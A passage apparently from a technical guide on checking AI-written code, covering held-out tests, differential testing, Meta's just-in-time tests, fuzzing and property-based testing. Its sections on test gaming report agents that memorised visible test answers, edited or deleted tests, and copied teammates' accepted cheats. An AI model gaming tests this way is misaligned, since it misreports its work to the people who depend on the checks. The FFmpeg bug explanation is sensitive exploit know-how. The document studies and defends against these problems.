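Zhao and colleagues call the whole gap reward hacking, which seems too strong, since their own inspection found that deliberate exploits were rare. More often, an agent built features that worked separately but failed together. The worst exploit was a "compiler" that stored the answers to the visible tests and looked them up. It passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the held-out ones. Earlier in the same run, the agent had written a genuine compiler that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the held-out ones. The automatic search discarded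 the genuine compiler because the fake one passed more of the visible tests. A team that asks an agent for several versions and keeps the one that passes the most tests could make the same mistake.

Showing the agent more tests doesn't reliably narrow the gap. When the researchers added visible tests that combined features, the gap fell from 35 points to 9 on one database task but rose by 25 points on the compiler task.

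### Detecting gamed tests

*EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2026) compared three ways to detect gaming: held-out tests, a check for edits to the test files, and an AI judge that reads the problem and the finished code. The researchers gave agents 154 hard programming contest problems in a folder where the agents could read and change the tests. They held back 30% of the test cases for each problem, up to ten.

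On the 145 problems with sound tests, clear cheating was rare, at 2.1% for Claude Code and 0.7% each for OpenAI's Codex and Google's Gemini CLI, all running models from 2025. Another 20.7% of Claude Code's solutions relied on a rough shortcut that worked for many inputs without solving the general problem. The other nine problems had faulty tests, such as ones that rejected some valid answers. Codex cheated on four of these, Claude Code on three and Gemini on two. Nine problems are too few for precise rates, but the difference suggests that a faulty test may push an agent towards cheating as well as delay a good change.

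Fourteen solutions passed the visible tests but failed a held-out test. Seven were cheating, three were rough shortcuts, and four were honest attempts that ran too slowly or missed a case. Someone studying cheating would count the honest attempts as false positives, but someone deciding whether to release the code would want to catch them too. However, three of Claude Code's shortcut solutions passed all the held-out tests, because those tests lacked the inputs that would have exposed them.

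The check for edited files mainly caught Gemini deleting the test script after its correct solution had passed, apparently to tidy up. The AI judge did best. On the problems with sound tests, GPT-5 as judge raised one false alarm and missed no known cheating. But the researchers had only 12 confirmed cases and didn't read most of the solutions that no detector had flagged. Contest programs are also short, and Gabor and colleagues note that others had much less success with AI judges on SWE-bench tasks, which are closer to ordinary software work.

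### Cheating that spreads between agents

Agents often read each other's work, which can spread cheating. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments on problems where one visible test expected a wrong answer, so every correct program failed. The instructions forbade writing code to suit particular tests and told agents to report any task they couldn't complete as specified. When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. Other agents could read a record of their teammates' submissions, where an automatic check marked code as accepted if it passed the visible tests. When agents saw an accepted cheat in this record, 94% of them cheated too.

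Rejecting the cheat only partly prevented further cheating. In one experiment, an AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but 34% of the agents that then saw the cheat in the record still cheated. When an honest agent warned its team about the faulty test, 20% cheated if the record hadn't yet labelled the cheat as accepted, compared with 82% if it had.

The results also depended on the model. Most of the experiments used one OpenAI model, but Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, and every task had a faulty test, so these rates don't show how often cheating starts in ordinary projects. But a shared code repository is also a record of accepted work, and agents read it before they write code. Vaid recommends marking work as accepted only after it passes hidden tests.

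### Keeping the tests independent of the author

A single held-out test with a sale of 100 and a refund of 30 would reveal Fault A in the importer. Held-out tests are most useful when they differ in kind from the visible ones. Zhao and colleagues also examined a C compiler that Claude had written under human supervision. It passed all of a well-known suite of over 900 test programs. On SpecBench, it passed 97.8% of the visible tests and 83.3% of the held-out ones, a gap of 14.5 points. Nearly all the failures involved invalid programs that a compiler should reject, and the well-known suite contained none. A similar held-out test for the importer would use a damaged invoice file.

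Held-out tests can also become less useful over time. A held-out test becomes a visible test if the team sends the agent the exact input and expected answer when it fails. The team can instead tell the agent which rule it broke, such as "refunds must reduce the total", and keep the numbers private. Even then, the team will need to add new held-out tests from time to time.

Whoever writes a change shouldn't be able to edit the tests used to check it. CI can ignore the author's copies of the test files and run the last approved versions on the change in a fresh environment. SWE-Bench Pro V2 similarly grades every fix in a clean container. This removes any tampering outside the submitted change, but somebody still has to check the change itself for forgeries, such as an imitation of a missing library. The expected answers also need protection. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous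 Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) mentions a benchmark that left the correct results in the graphics processor's memory, where the code under test could read them.

Locking the tests is somewhat inconvenient because some changes alter a program's behaviour on purpose, and the old tests then have to change too. The author can submit those test edits separately, so that a reviewer approves the new expected results before CI uses them. Deleted tests need particular attention. In the Java pull requests where agents' test changes could have raised coverage but didn't, Dipongkor and colleagues counted 82 deleted tests and 31 added ones.

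The third remedy is to have someone else write the tests, either a person or a second agent that works from the request and never sees the code. The tests then can't record whatever the faulty importer produces. But if the request leaves out how the company's files list refunds, the second author might make the same wrong guess as the first and also expect 130, so someone who knows the invoices has to supply the correct figure, 70.

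## Writing new tests for the change

Besides running the existing suite, a team can add tests for a specific change while that change waits for review. A language model usually writes these tests. It can generate inputs easily, but determining the correct output for each input is much harder, a difficulty known as the oracle problem.

### Where the expected answer comes from

Suppose the invoice importer replaces an older one that skipped refund lines, and the agent was asked to make refunds count. For a sale of 100 and a refund of 30, the correct result is 70. The old importer returns 100, and the agent's version returns 130 because of Fault A.

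In differential testing, the tester runs the old and new versions on the same input and compares the results, so nobody has to work out the expected answers in advance. This suits behaviour that should stay the same, such as the total of an invoice with only sales. But the test also flags a difference when the change is supposed to alter the result. For an invoice with sales of 100 and a refund of 30, it flags the agent's wrong total of 130, but it would also flag the correct total of 70. If the agent had forgotten refunds altogether, both versions would return 100 and the test would pass.

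The expected answer can also come from the stated intent: the request, the pull request's description and any linked discussion. *Testora* (2025) describes a tool that runs generated tests on the old and new versions and uses this text to judge whether each difference was intended. It would still miss the forgotten refunds, because there would be no difference to judge. Le-Cong, Le and colleagues (2026), in *PatchGuru*, avoid this problem by having a model turn the intent into assertions about how the two versions should relate. For the importer, they might look like this:

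```
sale = ("sale", 100)
refund = ("refund", 30)
assert new_total([sale]) == old_total([sale])
assert new_total([sale, refund]) == old_total([sale]) - 30
```

The last line expects 100 − 30 = 70, so it fails for both 130 and 100. Le-Cong and colleagues found a real case like this in Marshmallow, a Python library for checking data. A change was supposed to make it accept file addresses without a host name. The new code accepted addresses beginning with "file://" but, like the old code, rejected "FILE://" in capitals. Testora missed the fault because both versions rejected the capitalized form, but PatchGuru caught it.

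A third option is to have another agent write the program from the same request and compare the outputs. If the two programs disagree, at least one is wrong. This works only when they make different mistakes. Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, tested 48 agent-written programs for the same specification on a million random inputs. Two or more programs failed together on 429 inputs, compared with about 115 expected if failures were independent. Many of the shared failures came from hard or ambiguous parts of the specification. Majority voting among groups of three programs still reduced the average number of failures to 131, from 387 for single programs.

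In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) found the same pattern with twelve models on 224 programming problems. Voting among five programs raised average reliability from 0.88 to 0.91, less than half the gain that independent failures would have allowed. Programs from a single model gained even less, so a second implementation is more useful if a different model writes it. But if both models misread the request and returned 130, their agreement would make that answer look correct.

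### Meta's just-in-time tests

Becker, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Just-in-Time Catching Test Generation at Meta*, describe a system that writes tests for individual changes to Meta's own server code. It runs overnight on the previous day's changes, and only on those that another program has flagged as high risk, because it takes many tests to find one fault. Meta doesn't keep these tests in the codebase, so nobody has to maintain them. Applied to the importer, the procedure would go like this:

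1. Infer the intent. A language model reads the change, its title and its summary, and concludes that refunds should now count towards the total.
2. List the risks. The model describes ways in which an attempt to do this could go wrong. One is that the new code adds refunds instead of subtracting them.
3. Build a mutant for each risk by putting that fault into the old code. Here the model removes the condition that skips refund lines, so the mutant adds every amount.
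4. Write tests that pass on the old code and fail on the mutant. One such test requires that adding a refund to an invoice never raises its total. The old importer returns 100 with or without the refund, so it passes. The mutant's total rises from 100 to 130, so it fails.
5. Run the tests on the change. The agent's version also goes from 100 to 130, so the test fails and raises an alarm.
6. Filter the alarms, because most of them come from intended changes or bad tests.

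In this example the mutant contains exactly the mistake the agent made, which Becker and colleagues don't expect to happen often. They rely instead on decades of research suggesting that tests that detect small artificial faults also tend to detect real ones.

Because the tests must pass on the old code, they can detect only damage to behaviour that should have survived the change. A test that expects 70 fails on the old importer, which returns 100, so the procedure would discard it. The tests can catch a fault in a new feature only if the fault also breaks a rule that the old code obeyed, as Fault A does.

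The filter in the last step has two automatic parts. One uses rules to recognise common causes of false alarms, such as a crash in the program that runs the tests, or a test that requires a function to be called a certain number of times. The other uses several language models to estimate whether the changed behaviour is likely to be a surprise. People then decide which alarms to raise with the engineer who wrote the change.

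Becker and colleagues tested the models on 600 alarms and found that discarding the lowest-scoring ones cut human review by about 70%. When the models labelled an alarm false, they were right over 98% of the time. Becker and colleagues acknowledge that a filter that rejected every alarm would also have scored well, because almost all of them were false. They believe that none of the discarded alarms pointed to a real fault.

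More than half of the study's 22,126 tests came from an existing system that wasn't aimed at finding faults in the change, and only 0.2% of that system's tests raised an alarm. The table shows four other ways of making tests and how many changes those tests raised an alarm for.

| How the model made the tests | Tests | Changes tested | Changes with an alarm |
| :- | :- | :- | :- |
| From the old code, with no particular target | 4,499 | 1,185 | 43 (3.6%) |
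| From the old code, aimed at mutants | 754 | 322 | 5 (1.6%) |
| Treating the change itself as a mutant | 1,621 | 654 | 26 (4.0%) |
| Inferring the intent and its risks | 811 | 617 | 49 (7.9%) |

Inferring the intent of a change almost doubled the share of changes with an alarm, from 4.0% to 7.9%, with half as many tests. Using the change without inferring its intent raised alarms on only slightly more changes than ignoring it (4.0% against 3.6%), although tests written without regard to the change had more attempts per change. Most of the benefit seems to come from working out what could go wrong. These figures count all alarms, including any raised by intended changes in behaviour.

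### What the alarms cost in attention

From mid-September to the end of October 2025, Meta's team contacted 41 engineers about alarms that remained after filtering. Eight of the alarms were real faults, and four of those would have caused severe failures in production. For the other four, engineers added protective code in two cases and abandoned the change in two.

The hit rate was 19.5% (8 of 41), so about four out of five messages interrupted someone unnecessarily. If dismissing a false alarm takes five minutes, the 33 false alarms took 165 minutes in total, or about 21 minutes for each real fault and 41 for each severe one. That is a small burden compared with a serious outage. The estimate leaves out computing time and the work of the engineers who read hundreds of alarms by hand to develop the filters.

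Becker and colleagues reply that false alarms hardly slow anyone down, because engineers reported that dismissing one took only a few minutes. Engineers receive a message describing the change in behaviour, such as an expression that used to be true and is now false, and are asked whether they expected it. They need to look at the test only if they didn't. A question about the order of items in a large data structure would take much longer to answer, so the rules favour alarms that are easy to dismiss.

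This is a reasonable defence for 41 messages to 41 engineers, but it doesn't show what would happen if the same people received such messages every day. The approval fatigue that Anthropic described suggests that they might stop reading carefully. The question is also easiest to answer for someone who knows what the change was meant to do, and an engineer supervising an agent may know less about that. However, Becker and colleagues argue that a surprising result is worth investigating even when it turns out to be harmless, because it helps the engineer understand AI-written code.

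### Comparing a change with a trusted version

Differential testing is more informative when one of the versions is trustworthy. *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* (Wang, Pradel and Liu, 2025) compared 877 AI-written fixes that had passed the tests in SWE-bench Verified with the developers' own fixes for the same problems. The AI-written fixes came from three systems dating from early 2025 or before, so the paper's error rates may not apply to current agents.

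The benchmark had run only the test files that the developers changed along with their own fix. When Wang and colleagues ran all the developers' tests, 68 of the 877 fixes failed. They then used a tool called PatchDiff to look for differences those tests had missed.

PatchDiff first finds functions that the developers' tests call directly and that contain or lead to the changed code. It gives a language model both fixes and an example of how a test reaches the function, then prompts it to write a test that passes with one fix and fails with the other. It runs each promising test 20 times on both versions and discards any with inconsistent results.

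One fix was for SymPy, a mathematics library. With a certain setting turned off, SymPy wrongly rejected a point with real coordinates, giving an error about imaginary coordinates. The AI-written fix skipped the check for imaginary coordinates whenever the setting was off, which removed the error and passed the benchmark's tests. PatchDiff's test tried to create a point with an imaginary coordinate. The developers' version correctly rejected the point, but the AI-written version accepted it.

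PatchDiff found a difference in 260 of the 877 fixes, and 215 of those had passed all the developers' tests. Wang and colleagues checked 77 of the 260 by hand. They judged 22 wrong and 4 right, and couldn't decide about the other 51. Half of the 22 had already failed the developers' wider tests. The share of wrong fixes in the sample could be from 29% to 95%, depending on how many of the undecided fixes were wrong.

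Many cases remained undecided because a difference is a fault only if the program was supposed to do something else, and problem reports often don't specify the intended behaviour. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* points out that a difference is stronger evidence when the program should accept the input and the expected behaviour follows from the requirements. If two importers treat a refund of "thirty" differently, for example, neither is necessarily wrong.

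### Comparing a change with the old version

A team reviewing a new change has no trusted fix to compare it with, so it has to rely on the old version and the stated intent. Le-Cong and colleagues ran PatchGuru on 400 pull requests that developers had already merged. It produced 39 warnings, of which 24 were correct. Seven of the correct warnings concerned only a misleading description, while 12 identified previously unknown bugs in the code, all of which the developers confirmed. More than half of the false alarms came from unrealistic inputs, such as values that the rest of the program would never pass to the function.

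In *Behavioral Regression Detection for Pull Requests via Structured Oracles*, Fu, Qi and colleagues (2026) present a similar tool called ORION. A model lists what should stay the same in each changed function and what should change, then writes tests for both lists. They tried it on 77 pull requests that had broken something and 77 that apparently hadn't. ORION caught 49 of the faulty ones and raised false alarms on 34 of the others. Claude Code, asked to judge the same pull requests directly, caught 32 and raised 13 false alarms.

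A smaller comparison was less encouraging. It was limited to pull requests that change a single function, the only kind PatchGuru handles. Both tools completed 33 of these, 12 of which were faulty. Using the same model, each tool found two of the 12.

Fu and colleagues also ran ORION on 1,459 recently merged pull requests. It gave 28 warnings, which revealed nine likely bugs, and the projects' maintainers have confirmed eight of them. ORION took about 15 minutes per pull request, or roughly 40 hours of machine time per likely bug. It flagged 44% of the clean pull requests in the benchmark but only 2% of the merged ones, so the benchmark is a poor guide to how often a team would see false alarms. Fu and colleagues suggest using ORION as an advisory check that doesn't block merges.

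### Tests that copy the fault

A model that writes a test by reading the code may treat a fault as the intended behaviour. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring the Influence of Incorrect Code on Test Generation*, found that on real code, tests written from incorrect code detected bugs at a 47% worse rate. Zhao, Zhou and Cohen (2026), in *Evaluating and Mitigating the Misguidance Effect of Buggy Code*, then measured how often such tests record the fault as correct.

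The researchers used 318 Java functions, each in a faulty version and a repaired one. Eleven language models wrote tests from one version, and the researchers ran every test on both. A test that passes only on the faulty version treats the fault as correct behavior, while one that passes only on the repaired version detects the fault.

| What the model read | Tests that copy the fault | Tests that expose the fault |
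| :- | :- | :- |
| The faulty code | 3.84% | 2.98% |
| The repaired code | 0.46% | 8.51% |

When the models read faulty code, they wrote more tests that required the faulty behavior than tests that exposed it. Over half of all their tests from this code passed on both the faulty and correct versions, because the fault didn't change the results for the inputs they used. One faulty function, which compares two pieces of text, returned "not equal" for identical text stored in two different kinds of object. A model read the code and wrote a test requiring that result.

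Stronger models were more prone to copying faults into their tests. The models that wrote the most fault-exposing tests from repaired code also wrote the most fault-copying tests from faulty code, with a correlation of 0.90. This is probably because a model that follows code more accurately is also more likely to reproduce its mistakes. The models in the study date from around 2025, but this pattern gives no reason to expect that newer ones avoid the problem.

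Hiding the code while the model writes tests helps somewhat. Zhao, Zhou and Cohen had each model write a description of what the function was meant to do, then write tests from the description alone. Fault-copying tests fell to 2.69% and fault-exposing tests rose to 4.50%. Showing the model the code alongside the description removed most of the benefit.

However, *LLM-Based Test Generation* (Liang, Gan and colleagues, 2026) points out that a description a model writes from faulty code still depends on that code. A model that reads the importer might describe the function as adding up all the amounts in an invoice, and a test based on that description would again expect 130.

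### AI-written and human-written tests

*LLM vs. Human Unit Tests* (Vathana, Bhatt and colleagues, June 2026) seems to show that AI-written tests catch far more bugs than human-written ones. The study used 29 historical bugs from open-source Python projects. A test counted as catching a bug if it failed on the faulty version and passed on the repaired one. Tests written by Gemini 2.5 Flash caught 20 of the 29 bugs (69%), while human-written tests from the projects caught 5 (17.2%).

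The comparison between AI and human testers is unfair because the model could use a description of the bug and the edits that repaired it. These showed roughly where the fault was and what the right behaviour looked like. The people had written general tests without knowing about the bug. Vathana and colleagues acknowledge this and say that a direct comparison would need human testers with the same information. They also expect the model's advantage to disappear when nobody knows about the fault in advance.

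For eight functions in their study, a researcher and the model worked from the same information, but the fault-detection figures cover only the 29 historical bugs. That is a small sample, and the results come from a single model.

The study does support a narrower use of AI-written tests. After someone repairs a fault, a model can usually write a test that catches the same fault if it returns. A new change has no bug report or repair, so the 69% can't be used to estimate how many faults an AI-written test would find in it.

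Le-Cong and colleagues offer a somewhat fairer comparison, based on mutants. A set of tests has a mutation score equal to the share of mutants that make at least one test fail. PatchGuru's assertions scored 0.70, the developers' existing tests scored 0.58, and the two together scored 0.81. PatchGuru still had an advantage, because it targeted the function in question and had information about the purpose of the change. The combined score was higher than either score alone, so each set of tests caught mutants that the other missed.

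### The test that exposes Fault A

For the invoice with a sale of 100 and a refund of 30, each way of choosing the expected answer leads to a different test. The table shows the results four such tests would give for an importer that still skips refunds, the agent's importer with Fault A, and a correct importer.

| What the test requires | Skips refunds (100) | Fault A (130) | Correct (70) |
| :- | :- | :- | :- |
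| The same total as the old importer | Passes | Fails | Fails |
| A refund never raises the total | Passes | Fails | Passes |
| A total of 130, copied from the agent's code | Fails | Passes | Fails |
| A total of 70, from someone who knows the invoices | Fails | Fails | Passes |

Three of the four tests fail on Fault A. The comparison with the old importer also fails on the correct version, so a person has to decide whether the difference was intended. The rule about refunds passes on the correct version, but it would also pass on an importer that can't handle refunds. Only the test that expects 70 fails on both wrong versions and passes on the correct one.

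If the request had explained how this company lists refunds, a model could have written that test without reading the importer's code. Once the agent fixes Fault A, the team can add the test to the permanent suite, where it will fail if a later change brings the fault back.

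## Fuzzing the code with generated inputs

The tests described so far use inputs that a person or a language model chose for a reason. Fuzzing means running a program on a very large number of generated inputs and watching for failures. It requires no expected outputs, and it covers inputs that nobody would think to write.

CERT Polska's *Autonomous fuzzing process under LLM supervision* (2026) describes a bug in ModSecurity, a widely used filter that protects websites from malicious requests. A single request with an empty parameter could hang a server process. The same mistake was in three files, probably because somebody had copied it, and both code review and the existing tests had missed it.

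### The fuzzing loop

Purely random characters make poor tests, because most programs reject them at once. Most modern fuzzers are therefore coverage-guided. They record which code each input reaches and build on the inputs that reach something new:

```
saved = starting inputs
until time runs out:
    old = pick one input from saved
    new = old with a small random change
    run the program on new
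    if it crashes or takes too long:
        report new
    else if it reached code that no earlier input reached:
        add new to saved
```

The random change might delete or replace a character, or copy part of the file to another place. Researchers call this mutation, although here it changes the input rather than the program.

Saving inputs that reach new code can greatly reduce the number of tries a fuzzer needs. Suppose the importer accepts only files that begin with the letters INV, and checks the letters one at a time. Each character can have 256 values, so guessing all three at random takes 256³ tries on average, or about 16.8 million. With the loop above, a file that begins with I gets past the first check and reaches new code, so the fuzzer saves it and builds on it. If every change falls on the letter being guessed, each letter takes 256 tries on average, and all three take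 3 × 256 = 768.

This works only if a partly correct input reaches new code. If the importer compared all three letters at once, a file beginning with IN would trigger the same code as any other wrong file, and the fuzzer would not save it.

The loop can run indefinitely, so CERT Polska's system stops when further runs have become unproductive, for example because coverage has levelled off. Estimating how many faults remain is a separate problem, and it matters when deciding whether to release the code.

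### Harnesses, starting inputs and sanitizers

A fuzzer produces raw data, while the code under test may expect text, numbers or a list. A harness is the small program that turns the generated data into calls to that code. One for the importer could be very short:

```
def harness(data):
    text = data.decode("latin-1")
    try:
        read_invoice(text)
    except InvalidInvoice:
        pass
```

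The last two lines catch only the errors that the code is meant to raise when it rejects a bad file. Without them, the fuzzer would count nearly every malformed file as a crash. If they caught every kind of error, they would hide real crashes too.

In *Quality-Assured Fuzz Harness Generation via the Four Principles Framework*, Sheng, Chen and colleagues (2026) describe four jobs of a harness. It converts the data into suitable arguments, calls the program's functions in a meaningful order, handles errors without crashing, and releases the memory it used. Releasing memory matters because the fuzzer calls the harness repeatedly in the same process, so anything left over from one input can affect the next.

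The tester also supplies starting inputs, such as a few sample invoices. These already begin with INV and have the right general layout, so the fuzzer can focus on the code behind the early checks. A dictionary, a list of words and symbols such as "refund", lets the fuzzer insert a whole word instead of assembling it letter by letter.

In C and C++, a program can read or write beyond the memory it has reserved and keep running without a visible error, so these failures are easy to miss. A sanitizer is a set of extra checks that the compiler builds into the program to expose such errors. AddressSanitizer stops the program when it accesses memory it shouldn't, and LeakSanitizer reports memory that the program never released. The importer is written in Python, which does most of this checking itself, so sanitizers would be useful mainly for any of its packages that are written in C.

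A fuzzer that detects only crashes will miss a program that never finishes, so each run needs a time limit. The limit also prevents one slow input from using up the whole session.

### Harnesses written by AI

Preparing a library for fuzzing takes a lot of work. In *FuzzAgent*, Lyu, Chen and colleagues (2026) needed an average of 8 hours to set up each new library for one earlier AI tool and 12 hours for another. Their own system starts from the source code alone. Its agents build the library, prepare starting inputs and a dictionary, write a harness, run the fuzzer, and use the coverage results to improve the harness. On 20 C and C++ libraries, model fees averaged $3.17 per library, and the system covered 45% more branches than OSS-Fuzz, Google's service that continuously fuzzes over 1,000 open-source projects.

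A harness can compile, run and call the right function while testing very little. One AI-written harness for zlib, a compression library, reached the main compression function but never set an optional file header. The harness determines which functions run and in what order, so no generated input could reach the code that handles the header. The fix was to add a call that sets the header before compression starts.

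A wrong harness can also make a correct library crash. One harness for the video library libaom used part of each input to choose between two picture formats. One format stores colour at a quarter of the resolution of brightness, and the other stores both at full resolution. The harness always reserved only enough memory for the smaller format. For a 16 × 16 pixel picture, it reserved 64 bytes for each colour layer, but the larger format needs 256. When an input selected the larger format, the library read beyond the 64 bytes.

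An AI tool called PromeFuzz classified a crash as a bug in libaom because AddressSanitizer had correctly reported a memory error, with a trace that led deep into libaom's code. However, the harness had caused the crash. Lyu and colleagues compared four tools by examining every deduplicated crash that each tool had classified as a library bug.

| Tool | Crashes classified as library bugs | Real bugs | False alarms |
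| :- | :- | :- | :- |
| PromptFuzz | 89 | 5 | 94.4% |
| PromeFuzz | 316 | 1 | 99.7% |
| ProteusFuzz | 439 | 4 | 99.1% |
| FuzzAgent | 128 | 102 | 20.3% |

FuzzAgent's developers ran this comparison themselves, but the libraries' maintainers have acknowledged or fixed 90 of the 102 bugs it found. The improvement seems to come from better evidence about each crash. PromeFuzz had a model judge each crash from the trace and a summary of the library's functions, while FuzzAgent inspects the values in memory when the program crashes, then looks up the rules that apply to them. A newer model also helped, correctly reclassifying 14 of 20 false alarms that the original model had accepted as real.

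Maintainers sometimes agree that a reported behavior occurs but don't consider it a bug. The maintainers of the video library libvpx closed a report that it ran out of memory on an enormous picture. The format allows pictures of up to 65,536 × 65,536 pixels, so they considered the memory use normal. No agent could have found that expectation in the documentation.

Other projects have had mixed results. *Understanding Gaps in LLM Pipelines Towards Scalable Fuzzing Harness Generation* (2025) describes *HarnessAgent*, a system that produced 15 real crashes and 43 false ones. Most of the false crashes occurred because its harnesses called internal functions too early or with invalid arguments. CERT Polska's system tested 50 open-source projects for 21 days and reduced over 100,000 crashes to 696 distinct ones. It classified 550 of those as real and 141, or about 20%, as false alarms.

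Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) are much more positive about AddressSanitizer in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities*, calling it a perfect crash oracle and reporting that all 112 bugs they sent to Firefox using an earlier Claude model were real. The two sets of results are probably compatible. A sanitizer shows that a memory error occurred, but not whether the library or its caller was responsible. When a web page crashes an unmodified browser, a test harness can't have caused the error. A tester can likewise settle whether a doubtful crash is a real bug by reproducing it through the program's normal interface. Lyu and colleagues did this for seven of their 21 libaom bugs, using the library's own command-line tools.

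False alarms also make maintainers less willing to accept help. Sheng and colleagues contacted the maintainers of 50 projects about AI-written harnesses and bug reports. Of these, 58% never replied and 10% refused, and the main worry among those who answered was the flood of false reports from earlier tools. Before the researchers' system uses a harness, an agent looks for likely mistakes in it and writes inputs to trigger them. Maintainers have confirmed or fixed 29 of the system's 42 bug reports and rejected two.

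People write faulty harnesses too. When Sheng and colleagues used their system to audit 586 harnesses already in use, it found 53 problems, of which maintainers confirmed 45. Fixing the problems revealed two library bugs they had hidden, one of which had been in the encryption library OpenSSL for over 25 years.

### Fuzzing AI-written programs

Most fuzzing research concerns established libraries, but in *SAFuzz*, Yang, Inani and colleagues (2026) built a fuzzer for AI-written code. They wrote 12 versions of the prompt for each of 96 programming exercises from a public collection and had a model answer each one, which produced 1,152 programs. They used the collection's official tests to sort the programs into faulty and clean. They developed the system on half of the programs and evaluated it on the other half, 336 faulty and 240 clean.

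For each program, a model reads the exercise and the code and writes a harness. It takes the limits on the input from the exercise, for example that a number lies between 1 and 1,000,000, and favours demanding values such as the largest one allowed. If the harness doesn't compile, the model receives the error message and tries again. The harness has four oracles:

- The timeout oracle reports a program that runs for too long.
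- The crash oracle reports errors such as reading past the end of a list.
- The determinism oracle reports a program that gives different outputs for the same input.
- The overflow oracle looks for numbers that have become too large for their type, which can make a sum of large positive numbers come out negative.

None of these four checks requires the right answer to the exercise, so a program that quickly and consistently returns the wrong number can pass them all.

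SAFuzz also decides how long to fuzz each program. It estimates a probability *p* that the program is faulty, using measures of the code's complexity and a language model's scores for risks such as slow algorithms. It skips programs with a *p* below 0.3 and divides the total time *T* among the others:

time for program *i* = *T* × *p*ᵢ ÷ (sum of *p* over the programs it didn't skip)

For example, suppose three programs have probabilities of 0.8, 0.4 and 0.2, and there are 120 seconds available. SAFuzz skips the third program. The first gets 120 × 0.8 ÷ 1.2 = 80 seconds and the second gets 40.

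| Method | Faulty programs caught, out of 336 | Running time |
| :- | :- | :- |
| AI-written unit tests | 163 (48.6%) | 69 minutes |
| Fuzzing with equal time for every program | 245 (72.9%) | 337 minutes |
| SAFuzz | 226 (67.3%) | 141 minutes |
| Unit tests, then SAFuzz on programs that passed | 267 (79.5%) | 148 minutes |

Adding unit tests to SAFuzz raised the share of bugs caught from 67.3% to 79.5% and took only seven more minutes. This makes sense because unit tests can check whether the code's output is correct, while the fuzzer mostly detects crashes, slow runs and overflows.

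Skipping the programs that looked safe left some faults undetected. SAFuzz saved 195 minutes compared with equal fuzzing but caught 19 fewer faulty programs, so catching each of those would have taken about ten more minutes of machine time. That would be well worth it for code that handles payments. SAFuzz skipped 231 programs altogether, and 33 of them were faulty, so a low risk score is a poor reason to release a program without testing it.

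These percentages are a poor guide to ordinary AI-written code, because six of the 12 prompt versions asked for faults, such as an inefficient algorithm or the wrong type of number. Based on the fault rates Yang and colleagues give for each version, those six produced about 501 of the 672 faulty programs, or three quarters. Code written to be slow is easy for a timeout oracle to detect. The other prompts still produced a faulty program 27% to 35% of the time, but newer models have since surpassed the one tested.

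The programs were also short exercises with exact limits on their inputs. A company's importer may depend on a database and several other services, and the request for it may not specify how large a file can be. Yang and colleagues expect their risk estimates to need retraining before use on general software.

### Running a line without exposing its fault

Fuzzing is good at finding crashes, memory errors and hangs, because a fuzzer can detect them without any information about the program's purpose. It often misses plausible wrong answers and faults that require a rare combination of values. Random inputs can also miss a deliberately hidden trigger, such as the customer number in Fault D.

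Automated testing can miss a fault that only a rare value triggers. In 2026, Anthropic's model Claude Mythos Preview found a 16-year-old flaw of this kind in FFmpeg, software that many services use to process video. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), automated testing tools had run the faulty line five million times without detecting the flaw.

Carlini and colleagues explain that in the H.264 video format, each picture consists of one or more slices, and each slice consists of small blocks. FFmpeg numbers the slices from 0 and keeps a table of which slice each block belongs to. Each entry can hold a number from 0 to 65,535. FFmpeg initially sets every entry to 65,535, which means that no slice owns that position yet.

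When FFmpeg processes a block, it may compare the block's slice number with the table entry for the neighbouring position. If they match, it treats the neighbour as part of the same slice. At the edge of the picture there is no neighbour, so the entry is still 65,535. An ordinary picture has only a few slices, so FFmpeg might compare 3 with 65,535 and correctly find no match.

An attacker can make a picture with 65,536 slices, the last of which is number 65,535. At the edge of the picture, FFmpeg compares that number with the marker for a missing neighbour, which is also 65,535. Because the two match, it treats the missing neighbour as real and writes outside its reserved memory. The comparison gives the right result for every smaller slice number, so running it five million times on ordinary pictures does not expose the bug.

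Coverage doesn't lead a fuzzer towards the dangerous picture either. A picture with 40,000 slices is much closer to the failure than one with three, but both can run the same lines of code. When they do, the fuzzer doesn't save the larger one to build on, just as it didn't save IN when the importer compared three letters at once.

One way around this is to tell the fuzzer which values matter. *AIJon* (2026) describes experiments in which a language model added such hints to the code. The hints exposed flaws sooner in 16 cases but slowed the fuzzer down in 18. Even with hints, a fuzzer reached one flaw about 4 million times before triggering it.

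Another way is to add assertions that fail before the code crashes. *The Jagged Neurosymbolic Frontier* describes CODE-AUGUR, a system from the National University of Singapore. When its language model judges code safe, the model has to write the assumption behind that judgment into the code as an assertion. A fuzzer then searches for inputs that make the assertion fail, and saves those that come closer to doing so.

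An assertion helped expose a flaw in Little CMS, a library that converts colours. A special setting let a file declare 13 colour channels where the library expected one. The library stored the wrong number without failing, and much later another function read 13 values from memory meant for a four-byte pixel. An ordinary fuzzer got no signal when the channel counts first differed, but an assertion that they must be equal fails at that point.

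The assertion stays in the code and can catch related mistakes later. In the satellite navigation program GPSD, CODE-AUGUR had added an assertion that the number of visible satellites must stay below the size of a list. After developers fixed one function that overran the list, the usual sanitizers stopped reporting errors, but the assertion still failed because about ten other parts of the program could set the number too high. However, if the model interprets the code incorrectly, its assertion can preserve a mistake, just as an AI-written test can.

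Claude Mythos Preview found the FFmpeg flaw through a different kind of search, in which the model reads the code, identifies a possible flaw, and runs the program to test for it, using AddressSanitizer to confirm any memory error. Several hundred attempts on FFmpeg cost roughly $10,000 and also found other flaws. That is expensive for a routine change, but this method can find an unusual input that millions of random ones would miss.

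### Property-based testing

Fuzzing misses Fault A because 130 is a perfectly ordinary number, and the harness ignores the total anyway. A property-based test states a rule that all outputs must obey and checks it on generated inputs, so it amounts to fuzzing with a richer oracle. In symbols, for a program *f*, it checks that

for every input *x*: if *pre*(*x*) is true, then *P*(*x*, *f*(*x*)) is true

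Here *pre* describes the inputs that the program should accept, and *P* is the rule. A generator supplies the values of *x*. For the importer, the rule could be that a refund lowers the total by exactly its own amount:

```
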